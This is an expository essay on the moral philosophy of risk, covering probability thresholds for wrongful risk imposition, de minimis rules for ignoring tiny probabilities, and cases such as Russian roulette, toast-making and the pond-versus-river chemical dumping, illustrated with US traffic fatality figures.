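# Probability thresholds between permissible everyday risk and wrongful risk imposition

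## Everyday risk, wrongful risk and the idea of a threshold

To impose a risk on someone is to act in a way that has some chance of harming them. People do this every day when they drive, fry food in a block of flats or come to work with a cold. If morality ruled out every such act, it would rule out nearly everything, yet some risky acts seem plainly wrong even when they harm no one. Threshold views in the ethics of risk explain the difference by setting a probability of harm below which an agent may impose the risk, or may disregard it, and above which imposing it is wrong.

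In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith describes two cases that any such view has to classify correctly. In the first, A puts a bullet into one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and B, who is asleep, feels no fear and never finds out. In the second, A makes toast, with some chance of starting a fire that kills B, who lives next door. The first act is impermissible, but B has no complaint about the second. The risk is 1 in 6 with a six-chamber revolver and, by Smith's estimate, on the order of one in billions with the toaster.

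The roulette case is a *pure risk imposition*, meaning that the harm does not occur and the person exposed never learns of the risk. If the gun had gone off, or if B had woken up and seen it, one could blame A for the wound or the terror without mentioning risk. Smith finds three signs that A infringed one of B's rights, which is worse than merely doing something he ought not to have done. First, no amount of pleasure, A's or anybody else's, could justify the act. Second, B or a bystander could legitimately use force to prevent it, even extreme force. Third, it would be legitimate to punish A afterwards unless he had a strong reason or excuse. Smith offers these signs only as defeasible evidence. This caution seems right, since states also punish conduct, such as driving without a licence, that need not infringe any particular person's rights.

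### Rights, and what can override them

In this debate, a right is a person's claim against others that they not treat her in a certain way. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, and to *violate* a right is to infringe it without sufficient justification. An example from David McCarthy, which Smith retells, shows why philosophers distinguish the two. Someone suddenly falls ill and needs a drug to survive. The only supply within reach belongs to another person, who has plenty, and there is no time to ask. Taking the drug infringes the owner's right but seems permissible, so it is not a violation. Absolutists about rights disagree, because they hold that every infringement is a violation.

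Rights are closely tied to *constraints*, moral rules against a kind of act, such as killing, that hold even when the act would have better results. Robert Nozick treated constraints as nearly absolute, holding that one may not infringe a right even to reduce the total number of infringements. The threshold in threshold deontology is how bad the results must be before a constraint gives way, as in Nozick's exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror", so it is different from a risk threshold.

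Stockholm University's research plan *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* gives a reason to consider rights as well as which risks people may impose. Whether someone may defend himself against an act, or claim compensation for it, depends on whether he has a right against it, and that can't be inferred from whether the act is permissible. For example, a sick person who takes someone else's drug does nothing impermissible but may still owe the owner something.

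### The Risk Thesis and the problem of paralysis

When the gun does not fire, it is unclear which right of B's A has infringed. The right not to be harmed by A does not apply, because B suffers no harm. Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek both argue that exposure to risk is itself a harm, Finkelstein because it lowers the person's welfare and Oberdiek because it reduces the person's autonomy by narrowing their options. Smith doubts that this solves the problem by itself, and he seems correct. If all exposure to risk is harm, then making toast harms the neighbours, and we still need to explain how that differs from roulette.

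A more direct answer is the *Risk Thesis*, the claim that people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, however small. It deals with the sleeper at once. It also runs into the *problem of paralysis*, the objection that a right against every risk would forbid nearly all ordinary activity. Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm (the Risk Thesis).
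2. Nearly every ordinary act exposes somebody to some risk of harm.
3. So nearly every ordinary act infringes somebody's right.
4. Acts that infringe a right are impermissible.
5. So nearly every ordinary act is impermissible.

Nozick raised the difficulty in 1974, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. According to the Stockholm University plan, he considered two solutions, banning all risky acts or allowing them and compensating anyone harmed, and neither is entirely satisfactory. Later, Peter Railton saw paralysis as a reason to doubt that there is a right against risk. Dennis McKerlie concluded in 1986 that a theory of rights cannot deal with risk satisfactorily. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1990 that avoiding paralysis would require a threshold between risks that violate rights and risks that do not, that any such threshold would be vague, and that there would be far too many rights against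 risk. As late as 2011, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff remarked that risk had not really become established in moral philosophy as a topic in its own right.

Step 2 is hard to deny, so the argument has two weak points, steps 1 and 4. McCarthy rejects step 4. On his view, and Michael Zimmerman's similar one, the strength of a right against a risk equals the badness of the harm multiplied by its probability. If the toaster gives B a one-in-a-billion chance of death, then B's claim that A not make toast is a billionth as strong as B's claim that A not kill him. Almost any reason can override a claim that weak, so A infringes B's right every morning but does so permissibly.

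The usual objection is that this trivializes rights. The reasons for making toast are trivial, and if they can override a right, the right must be even more trivial. Smith adds that one need not be an absolutist to object, only hold that pleasure alone never justifies infringing a right. That principle fits the drug case but still rules out making toast, which has little to recommend it besides a small pleasure.

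This does not clearly refute McCarthy. The principle about pleasure draws its support from cases where harm is certain or at least likely, and he could answer that nobody has tested it on claims a billion times weaker. But B may not use force to stop the toast, and no court may punish A for it, so the right that A supposedly infringes has none of the marks by which Smith recognised a right in the roulette case. Nobody seems to lose anything, at least in the toast case, if we deny that B has such a right.

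### The High Risk Thesis

Denying it means giving up step 1, and the obvious repair is to put a lower limit on the risks that the right covers. The *High Risk Thesis* is the claim that people have a right only against risks above a threshold. As a formula, with *E* for the evidence that the agent has at the time:

Act *a* wrongs person *i* if P(*a* harms *i* | *E*) > *t*.

"Harms" is causal here. B has some chance of dying in a house fire whether or not A makes toast, and only the chance of a fire caused by A's toaster counts. Because "if" gives only a sufficient condition, the principle implies that roulette is wrong but leaves toast undecided until one adds that a risk at or below *t* infringes no right against risk. Even then, an act below *t* can be wrong for another reason, such as breaking a promise.

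The formula classifies both cases correctly, but the problem is that it does so for almost any value of *t*, since one in a billion and 1 in 6 differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. Most of the risks people worry about in practice, including driving, lie between the two. The high probability also doesn't settle what is wrong with roulette, because mixing the loaded gun with enough empty ones and drawing one at random brings the odds below any *t*.

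### What a car journey imposes

The best figures for driving come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For 2024, the last year with a full count, its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 39,254 deaths over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. The rate has since fallen to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for January to June 2026, but the first half of a year tends to be safer. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in the first half and 1.15 in the second.

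At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability that somebody dies on a 10-mile trip is about 1 in 8 million. For a long driving life of 800,000 miles, or about 13,000 miles a year for sixty years, multiplying the rate by the distance gives 0.0095, or about 1 in 100. At the 2025 rate, the figures are 1 in 9 million and 1 in 114.

Those figures include the driver's own death, which is not a risk she imposes on others. Of the people who died in 2024, 8,553 were pedestrians, cyclists and others outside any motor vehicle, 22 percent of the total. According to NHTSA's crash tables, another 17,222 were in or on a vehicle that crashed with at least one other, so each death involved a driver whose car the victim was not in. Together the two groups make up 66 percent of the deaths. This is an upper limit on the share that drivers cause outside their own cars, because some of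 the 17,222 caused the crash themselves. The remaining third died in single-vehicle crashes. Some of them were passengers, on whom the driver also imposed a risk, though most had agreed to the ride.

| Distance driven | Any death | Deaths outside the driver's own vehicle (the 66 percent) | Deaths outside any motor vehicle (the 22 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 39 million |
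| One year, 13,300 miles | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 800,000 miles | 1 in 105 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 480 |

Is driving above the threshold or below it? The formula gives no answer until somebody makes several choices that its few symbols conceal.

### Choices inside the formula

One question is whose probability to use. By the time A pulls the trigger, the cylinder has stopped, and a person who could see into the gun would put B's chance of dying at zero. On that view, B faces no risk, and a pure risk imposition of this sort could not exist. The formula therefore uses the probability supported by A's evidence. It should not use A's opinion, because a careless person could then lower the risk just by being confident. The evidence may still not support a single number. According to NHTSA, 30 percent of traffic deaths in 2024 came in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, and its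 estimated state death rates for 2025 range from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A sober driver in Rhode Island has good reason to think that the national average overstates the risk of her trip, but it is less clear which narrower average she should use instead.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that people hardly ever know probabilities outside textbook cases with dice and coins, and that they are simplifying when they treat an expert's figure as known. For a person who has to rely on the expert, the chance that the expert is mistaken may be the larger part of the risk. Suppose an engineer puts a danger at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that her model is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The listener should then work with about one in a million, a thousand times the stated number. Hansson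 also gives the example of a revolver that he has opened, checked and found empty. He would say he knows that it is unloaded, but if somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he would say no. He thinks this is quite rational, because how much doubt a person may disregard depends on what is at stake. If he is right, the agent's confidence is a poor guide to the *P* in the formula when the harm is gravest.

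A threshold view also needs a separate *t* for each grade of harm, or some way of converting one grade into another. Smith restricts "harm" to physical injury and death, but injury is far more common. NHTSA counts 74 people injured per 100 million miles, about sixty times the death rate, so a 10-mile trip has about a 1 in 135,000 chance of injuring someone, including the driver. On these totals, the trip is well below Smith's illustrative threshold of 1 in 500,000 for death but above it for injury. The Stockholm University plan would add a further complication by letting the strength of a right vary with how much its holder values the thing it protects.

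The formula also concerns the risk to one person, *i*, while road statistics give the risk that anybody is harmed. If the 1-in-13-million chance of a death outside the car falls evenly on ten thousand people along the route, each of them bears a risk of about 1 in 130 billion, which is less than B bears from the toaster. Almost no driving therefore imposes a risk on any one person that comes near a plausible *t*. The risk to the whole group comes a good deal nearer, and few people would call it negligible over a lifetime of driving. The gap between individual and group risk is most extreme in a *distributed risk*, where each member of a group bears a low risk but someone in the group is likely to come to harm.

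Applying a threshold also requires choosing which unit of conduct to test. Counting all deaths, driving 168 miles is enough to reach Smith's threshold of 1 in 500,000, so a driver can stay below it on every trip and exceed it within a week. The formula doesn't specify whether *a* is the trip, the commute or the decision to own a car. Continuing activities have no natural unit. A faulty gas heater imposes a risk for as long as it runs, so its probability of harm is undefined until someone specifies a period, such as an hour, a year or the life of the heater. The period over which harm is counted also matters. A chemical in the water supply may take thirty years to cause cancer, and a threshold that counts only harm in the next twelve months would allow the chemical.

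Finally, the formula has no term for benefits. Suppose *t* is 1 in 10,000, and a driver rushing a bleeding stranger to hospital gives a pedestrian a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Taken literally, the formula implies that she wrongs the pedestrian, however much good the drive does. Someone who finds that too harsh can let *t* rise with the benefit, but *t* then loses much of the appeal of a fixed line. Or they can read the formula as a test only of whether a right is infringed. The driver then infringes the pedestrian's right, but saving the stranger's life justifies it, just as saving the sick person's life justified taking the drug. This second reading seems to capture better what the driver owes, because it leaves room for her to owe the pedestrian compensation if she hits him, and perhaps more care than usual on the way.

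### Two lines and the ground between them

So far *t* has been a *prohibition threshold*, a probability of harm above which imposing the risk is forbidden or violates a right. Many discussions of small risks instead concern a *de minimis threshold*, a probability below which an agent may ignore a risk in deciding what to do. The two are easy to confuse because both separate small risks from large ones. The High Risk Thesis implies only that a risk below *t* infringes no right, not that anyone may ignore it. The driver on her 10-mile trip might infringe no one's rights and still have a reason to slow down outside a school.

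A single line could hardly do both jobs. Put it at 1 in 10,000, and a driver whose trip carries 1 in 8 million may disregard the risk altogether, so that she has no reason on that score to switch on her headlights, even if they would halve the danger at no cost. Put it at one in a billion, and the trip is forbidden, which brings back paralysis. The natural arrangement is to have two, with the de minimis line, *d*, far below the prohibition line:

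- below *d*, the agent may leave the risk out of account;
- between *d* and *t*, she must weigh it against the benefits of the act and the cost of precautions;
- above *t*, she may not impose it, or needs a justification strong enough to override a right.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lower threshold *d* is one in a billion and the upper threshold *t* is 1 in 10,000. Russian roulette is then above *t*, and a toaster with a one-in-several-billion chance of causing harm is below *d*. The drive falls between them, so speed, sobriety and the purpose of the journey all matter to whether it is permissible.

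The two lines also need different defences. A de minimis line is a rule about how to decide, and it applies as much to risks that a person runs alone as to risks she imposes on others. One reason for such a rule, given by Hansson, is that people cannot reason with every uncertainty at once and have to treat some as settled for the time being. This reason concerns the agent's limits and gives B no grounds for accepting a risk that A imposes. A prohibition line has to be justified by what B can demand of A. Someone can therefore hold both that every risk, however slight, deserves some weight in deciding and that people have rights only against large risks.

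## Treating very small probabilities as zero

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, gives some weight to every possible outcome. The agent assigns each outcome of an act a number for how good or bad it is, its *utility*, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. She should choose the act with the highest total. A de minimis rule removes the least likely outcomes before she does the sum:

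1. List the possible outcomes of the act.
2. Drop every outcome whose probability is below *d*.
3. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the expected utility of what remains, and compare it with the totals for the other acts.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, writes the procedure as a formula, where φ is the statement that none of the dropped outcomes happens:

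DEU(*A*) = Σ Pr(*O* | *A* and φ) × *u*(*O*)

The extra step can reverse a decision. Suppose someone is thinking of driving 10 miles to buy tablets for a friend's headache, with a 1 in 8 million chance that somebody dies on the way. She values the relief at 1 and a death at −10 million. The possible death then contributes about −1.25, so the drive is worth −0.25 and she should stay at home. If *d* is one in a million, the chance of death falls below it and counts as zero, so the drive is worth 1 and she should go.

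In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007) uses "de minimis test" for any instruction that makes a decision depend on whether an outcome's probability is below a low threshold. A public agency might permit every risk below the threshold, or use the threshold to select which risks to analyze fully. Adler's "outcomes" include the truth of a scientific model, so an analyst who leaves out a theory of how a toxin causes cancer because it is improbable is also applying a de minimis test.

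### Early attempts to fix the line

The idea is older than expected utility theory. Jacob Bernoulli called something "morally certain" if its probability is so close to certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and "morally impossible" if its probability is as small as that difference. According to Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the limit for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges could not adjust it to favour one side.

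His nephew Nicolaus applied the idea to a puzzle he had devised, now known as the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. He wins one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Nicolaus suggested treating any game longer than five tosses as morally impossible, which makes the game worth about two and a half ducats.

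In his 1777 essay on moral arithmetic, the French naturalist Buffon argued that people may disregard anything with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, because they disregard even death at that probability. His example was a man of 56 who feels healthy and gives no thought to dying within the next day, although mortality tables put the chance at about 1 in 10,000. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*.

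In his 1943 book *Les probabilités et la vie*, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed a scale of limits below which a probability could be treated as zero. He set the limit for one person's conduct at one in a million, roughly the chance that a Parisian would die in a traffic accident on a given day. He divided this by about a billion to get 10⁻¹⁵ for humanity as a whole, and proposed 10⁻⁵⁰ for the observable universe.

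Buffon's argument is about a risk that a man runs himself and can do little about. It doesn't carry over well to risks imposed on others, or to anyone responsible for many people. An insurer with a million clients aged 56 should expect about a hundred of them to die each day, and if A exposed B to Buffon's chance of death every day for a year, B's chance of dying would be about 1 in 28. Borel's scale at least lowers the limit as the group grows. But both limits rest on what people happen to disregard. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old treatise on life insurance, notes that Condorcet got a very different fraction by another method. It concludes that any such fraction is arbitrary, though a man might usefully find out which risks his own temperament lets him disregard.

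In an experiment by Neugebauer, subjects valued shortened versions of the St Petersburg game about the same whether or not they included prizes with chances below 1 in 16. This is some evidence that people disregard such chances when valuing prizes, but 1 in 16 would be a terrible threshold for deciding which risks they may impose on each other. If someone picks at random from three six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires at a sleeper, the sleeper has a 1 in 18 chance of being shot, which this threshold would treat as zero.

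### What the rule is for

One purpose of treating very small probabilities as zero is to save effort. Adler argues that this is the only promising defence of the practice. He thinks a perfectly rational decision-maker who always complied with morality would have no use for a de minimis test, whether or not morality is only about consequences. But real officials have limited time and attention, so they can't consider every possibility. For example, infinitely many curves could relate the dose of a chemical to its effect, and an analyst has to leave nearly all of them out.

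Officials may also apply moral standards badly, and a bright line may be easier to enforce. Adler is sceptical, because checking compliance with the line requires a risk assessment, which people can also dispute. He doesn't endorse any particular test, even as a way to save effort. Some shortcuts presumably save enough time to justify their inaccuracy, but nobody has worked out how to identify them.

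A second purpose is to keep the precautionary principle usable. In its crudest form, the principle requires precautions against any activity that might cause serious harm. That would rule out both using a new pesticide, which might poison someone, and doing without it, since the harvest might fail. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) discusses this objection as the charge of absolutism. One answer is a de minimis line, which limits the principle to possibilities that are likely enough to count. This answer works only if people can draw the line before they know which precautions they want.

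Finally, the rule stops tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes from determining every choice. In Smith's version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says that he will otherwise order a nuclear strike that kills billions. You don't believe him, but you can't rule out that he is telling the truth. If the probability is one in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several expected deaths, so expected utility theory requires you to hand it over. If you assign a lower probability, the stranger can get the same result by threatening a worse disaster.

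Smith also points out that many people would not kill an innocent person to prevent headaches, however many, but would drive to a pharmacy to cure one. Expected utility theory can't easily accommodate both attitudes. If each headache is equally bad, a death must be infinitely bad to outweigh any number of them, and an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The theory would then rule out the drive as well as the killing, because the drive carries a small risk of killing someone. Ignoring the possibility of a death when its probability is below *d* makes the two attitudes consistent.

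Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, defends the policy of treating small probabilities as zero before calculating expected utility, and calls it *Nicolausian discounting* after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Pruss (2023) argues that the paradoxes behind the policy don't depend on infinity, and so can't be dismissed as irrelevant to practical decisions on that ground. His example is a St Petersburg game that stops after a fixed number of tosses. If it stops after 200, the expected winnings are 100 ducats, but a player who paid that much would lose money about 127 times in 128.

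### The price of discounting

Whether these benefits are worth having depends on the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth making, but after 50,000 trades the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

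There are only three ways to respond, and each has a cost:

- **Take every trade.** Beckstead and Thomas call this *recklessness*. It means giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. On weak further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, and has to rank some gambles above every prize they could pay.
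- **Refuse some trade.** This is *timidity*. At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight loss of probability.
- **Deny that "better than" carries over.** Each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. This abandons the principle that if *X* is better than *Y*, and *Y* better than *Z*, then *X* is better than *Z*.

Nicolausian discounting is a kind of timidity, and it gives odd results near the threshold *d*. If *d* is one in a million, a chance just below *d* of killing a billion people counts for less than a chance just above *d* of killing one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about bad outcomes even harder to accept than timidity about good ones. Discounting also still requires agents to take some long shots. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the agent must give up any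 certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of something good enough, and so must still hand the wallet to a slightly more credible mugger.

They conclude that timidity is hard to justify, but they don't recommend recklessness either. This seems fair, and it leaves Monton's policy as a candidate with known drawbacks. The more basic problem is that the policy, as he and others usually state it, requires a list of outcomes, and people can write that list in more than one way.

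### A lottery in which somebody must die

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, each bearing a different person's name, and the person whose ticket is drawn dies. Let the threshold *d* be 1 in 100,000. If the operator lists each person's death as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in a million, so he treats them all as zero and ignores a certain death. If he lists a single outcome, "somebody dies", its probability is 1 and he has to count it.

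This lottery also makes Smith's formula undefined. The formula uses probabilities calculated on the assumption that none of the dropped outcomes happens, but one of them must happen, so the assumption has probability zero.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In Smith's example, 1 in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. If he drills a hole to hang a painting, he has a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing each kind. If he treats probabilities below 1 in 15,000 as zero, he may drill if he lists the two kinds separately, but perhaps not if he combines them into a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing asbestos, even though both kinds are equally harmful. Expected utility theory gives the same answer either way.

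In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) vary the group of people under consideration, instead of the description of the outcomes, to reach a case in which a death is ignored.

1. No single probability is negligible in every context. Peterson, whose view they take as their starting point, thinks that the line is vague but that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is clearly below it. In a world of 10²⁰ people, however, that risk would kill about a hundred million of them.
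2. So the line has to depend on context, including how many people face the risk.
3. The same risk can then be negligible for each small group considered separately but not for the whole population.
4. If decision-makers apply the rule group by group, they may together ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone. A certain death is not negligible.
5. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they need to know much more than ordinary agents can. To decide whether a new chemical poses a negligible risk, a regulator would have to consider future generations and the other chemicals that people will introduce.
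6. If they may choose either approach, they can get contradictory answers.

The lottery fits this pattern. Each household of four has a 1 in 250,000 chance of losing a member, which is below *d*, so 250,000 households could each apply the rule correctly and together ignore a certain death. The remedy is easy here because anyone who knows the lottery's rules can see that somebody will die. Step 5 matters because, for most real risks, nobody has a complete list of the separate chances of harm.

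### Ways to repair the rule

Smith uses his drill example to show that the rule fails when applied to the most detailed list of outcomes, which one might prefer because it contains the most information. Besides asbestos, the drill could release plaster, wood or concrete, and specifying the exact quantities gives millions of possible outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. The rule then ignores all of them, including those in which nothing bad happens.

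Lee-Stronach has suggested a threshold based on odds, where an outcome is negligible only if it is very unlikely compared with some other outcome on the list. In the lottery all the deaths are equally likely, so none is negligible and the operator has to count them, which is the right result. But the problem returns if the operator first tosses a coin and holds the lottery only if it lands heads. Each death then has a probability of 1 in 2 million, while "tails and nobody dies" has a probability of one half, so each death is a million times less likely than the harmless outcome. If the threshold is set at odds of 1 in 100,000, the operator may treat every death as negligible and so ignore an even chance of killing somebody.

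A better repair is *tail discounting*, which Beckstead and Thomas formulate and then criticise. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and asks how likely she is to get a given outcome *or anything worse*. The outcome belongs to the bad tail, which she discounts, only if that combined probability is below the threshold. She treats the best outcomes in the same way. In the coin-toss lottery, the chance of a death or anything worse is one half, so she counts it however many names are on the list. This seems to solve the problem of how outcomes are described, but the problem of who is deciding remains. If a million firms each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, each firm discounts the death it might cause, even though the expected number of deaths across all the firms is one.

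A defender of the rule could say that Lundgren and Stefánsson demand too much knowledge. To apply the rule to a whole population, an agent needs only an upper limit on the number of risks and the number of people exposed to each, not an exact forecast. Suppose a regulator is confident that there will never be more than 1,000 chemicals of a certain kind, and that no more than 10 million people will encounter each of them. If she disregards only chances of death below 10⁻¹² for each person and chemical, she can conclude that the expected number of deaths from everything she disregards is at most 0.01, without predicting which chemicals will come to market.

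This reply weakens step 5, but it also makes the rule less useful. A limit that is safe for the whole population is so low that the regulator could rarely show that a real chemical falls below it, so she would still have to analyse nearly all of them. The rule would then save her little effort, and Adler found saving effort the most promising defence of the rule.

Smith avoids some of these demands by treating *d* as an input to a decision, like the agent's utilities, so his theory need not specify its value. Monton similarly relies on judgments about particular choices to help set it. This may be enough for a theory of which preferences are coherent, but it does not help a regulator decide whether she may ignore a chemical, because she would have to decide that before she could set *d*.

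### When the safer option costs nothing

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection, which applies only if the agent disregards small risks completely. Suppose a committee has to rank two playground paints solely by their effects on health. The paints are the same except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability that such a child will use the playground is below *d*, the committee must rank the paints as equal. But a rule for handling risk should favor the safe paint, because it is at least as good whatever happens and better if such a child uses the playground.

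The rule also treats all the risks it drops as equal. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent who ignores improbable states is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one.

Letting discounted risks break ties helps only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. Tail discounting breaks ties by giving extreme outcomes an infinitesimal weight, so the committee chooses the safe paint. But if the committee also considers price and the safe paint costs a penny more, the penny outweighs the child's risk of cancer, because any ordinary consideration outweighs an infinitesimal one. It would be more sensible to give the risk its ordinary weight once someone has noticed it. A penny is a small price even for a tiny reduction in the risk, and the committee has already done the thinking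 the rule was supposed to save.

This suggests that the rule is most defensible as a policy about what to investigate. People may stop looking for further possibilities when the search would take more effort or money than it is likely to be worth. This doesn't justify ignoring a possibility that they have already found and could remove with almost no effort or expense.

### Ignoring a risk and wronging nobody

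Even a sound de minimis rule would not show that a risk below *d* wrongs nobody. Saving effort, resisting Pascal's mugging and Hansson's reason for such a rule all matter only to the person deciding. Suppose a van driver reasonably gives no thought to a rare wheel fault, and the wheel comes off and breaks a pedestrian's leg. He may have deliberated exactly as he should have, but that does not settle whether the pedestrian had a claim against him or whether he now owes her anything.

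It also doesn't follow that a risk, small or large, may be ignored because it is permissible to impose. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is likely to help her. If she consents, the doctor who prescribes it wrongs no one, but both of them must still take the side effects into account.

A low probability doesn't always make it permissible to ignore a risk. Smith imagines drawing a ticket from a barrel that holds one marked ticket and any number of blanks, and killing an innocent person if the ticket is marked. He thinks anyone considering this would have to take the death into account, however many blanks there are, even if the drive to the pharmacy were more dangerous. This is one of his reasons for measuring de minimis risk by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable.

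Inferring "A does B no wrong" from "A may ignore this risk" requires the further premise that B can't reasonably demand that A take account of any risk below *d*. This premise is plausible for ordinary driving, because B probably drives too, or depends on people who do, and would find life very difficult if everyone had to consider every remote accident. It is much less plausible for the barrel of tickets, because whoever draws a ticket already knows about the danger and could remove it by not drawing, and B gains nothing from a practice that lets the person drawing overlook it.

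## A right against high risk and the cases that challenge it

Anyone who draws a ticket from Smith's barrel should take into account the death he might cause, but it doesn't follow that he wrongs the person who might die. The High Risk Thesis gives people a right only against risks above a threshold *t*, so it implies that he doesn't wrong that person if the barrel holds enough blanks. Critics test the thesis with Russian roulette at very long odds, and with a chemical that exposes each of a million people to a small risk.

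### One loaded revolver among 100,000

Suppose *t* is Smith's illustrative 1 in 500,000. A has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping B and pulls the trigger. The chance that he shoots B is 1 in 600,000, which is below *t*, so under the High Risk Thesis A infringes no right against risk.

Smith thinks he does, because the act has the same signs of an infringement as ordinary roulette. Smith is inclined to think that even extreme force and severe punishment could be warranted.

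Lowering the threshold *t* doesn't solve the problem. Russian roulette with about 167 million revolvers would still seem wrong, even though it would be as safe for B as living next to a toaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing him.

A defender of the thesis can resist part of this. It is hard to believe that a bystander may kill A to prevent a 1-in-600,000 chance of B's death, since B would almost certainly survive anyway. People may also be reacting more to the gun at B's head than to the odds. But knocking the gun out of A's hand seems justified, and so does some punishment, while nobody may knock a slice of bread out of A's hand because his toaster might start a fire. The High Risk Thesis does not explain this difference.

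### The pond and the river

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, adapted the chemical case from McKerlie. A wants to get rid of a toxic chemical without paying for safe disposal. In Smith's version, A can dump it in a pond he shares with B, which gives B a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance of harm. If the million risks are independent, the probability that at least one person comes to harm is

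1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent (Smith prints 64). The river is therefore more than 600 times as likely as the pond to harm somebody. The expected number of victims is 1 for the river and 0.001 for the pond.

The High Risk Thesis nevertheless favours the river:

1. The pond gives B a risk above *t*, so dumping the chemical there infringes his right.
2. The river gives each person downstream a risk below *t*, so dumping it there infringes nobody's right.
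3. Other things equal, an act that infringes no right is better than one that infringes a right.
4. So, other things equal, A should use the river.

In McCarthy's own figures, using the pond gives the neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which he assumes is high, and using the river gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance, which he assumes isn't. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 times greater for the river. He thinks that if a given saving can't justify using the pond, it can't justify using the river either.

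Choosing a different *t* would not avoid this result. If *t* is one in a billion, A infringes a right by imposing a 1 in 900 million risk of death on one person. But he infringes no right by imposing a 1 in 1.1 billion risk on each of 8 billion people, even though he should expect about seven of them to die.

The problem also arises when the risks are not independent. If the chemical would harm either everyone downstream or no one, there is a 1 in a million chance that it harms all million people. The expected number of victims is still 1, and each person's risk is still below *t*.

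A defender of the High Risk Thesis can best reply that other things aren't equal. A has a strong reason to avoid harming people, whether or not he would infringe their rights, and using the river is much worse in that respect. So using it could be wrong even if he has no right-based reason to avoid it. This reply blocks the conclusion, but it seems that anyone downstream could demand that A stop, and could take hold of the barrel if he refused. If A infringes no one's right, it is unclear what entitles them to do that.

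A right against high risk can also make a person's complaint depend on what the agent knows about her. Stephen Perry, whose view is discussed in Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012), argues that a risk figure for a group often reflects what people don't know about its members. If a toxin makes a quarter of exposed workers ill, this may be because a quarter of them have some trait that makes them vulnerable. Suppose the river is like this, and one person downstream is certain to fall ill. If A knows who she is, her risk on his evidence is 1 and he infringes her right, but if he doesn't know, her risk is 1 in a million and he doesn't infringe it. The same person falls ill either way, so it is odd that she should have no complaint just because A doesn't know who she is.

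Driving has the same structure as the river case. A 10-mile trip gives each of ten thousand people along the route a risk of about 1 in 130 billion, so the High Risk Thesis implies that the driver infringes nobody's right, which seems correct. But if she is so drunk that the trip is a hundred times as dangerous, each person's risk is 1 in 1.3 billion. That is still far below *t*, so the thesis implies that she infringes nobody's right against risk in this case either. Yet the police may stop her by force, and a court may punish her. A defender of the thesis could again appeal to reasons other than rights, but drunk driving is a standard example of wronging others by endangering them.

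### McCarthy's return to the Risk Thesis

McCarthy responds by giving up the threshold and defending the Risk Thesis, but holds that small infringements are often permissible. He takes two ideas from Thomson. One is that a person who infringes a right generally owes its holder compensation. The other is the *Trade-off Idea*, that an infringement is permissible, at least roughly, if its benefits sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right's holder.

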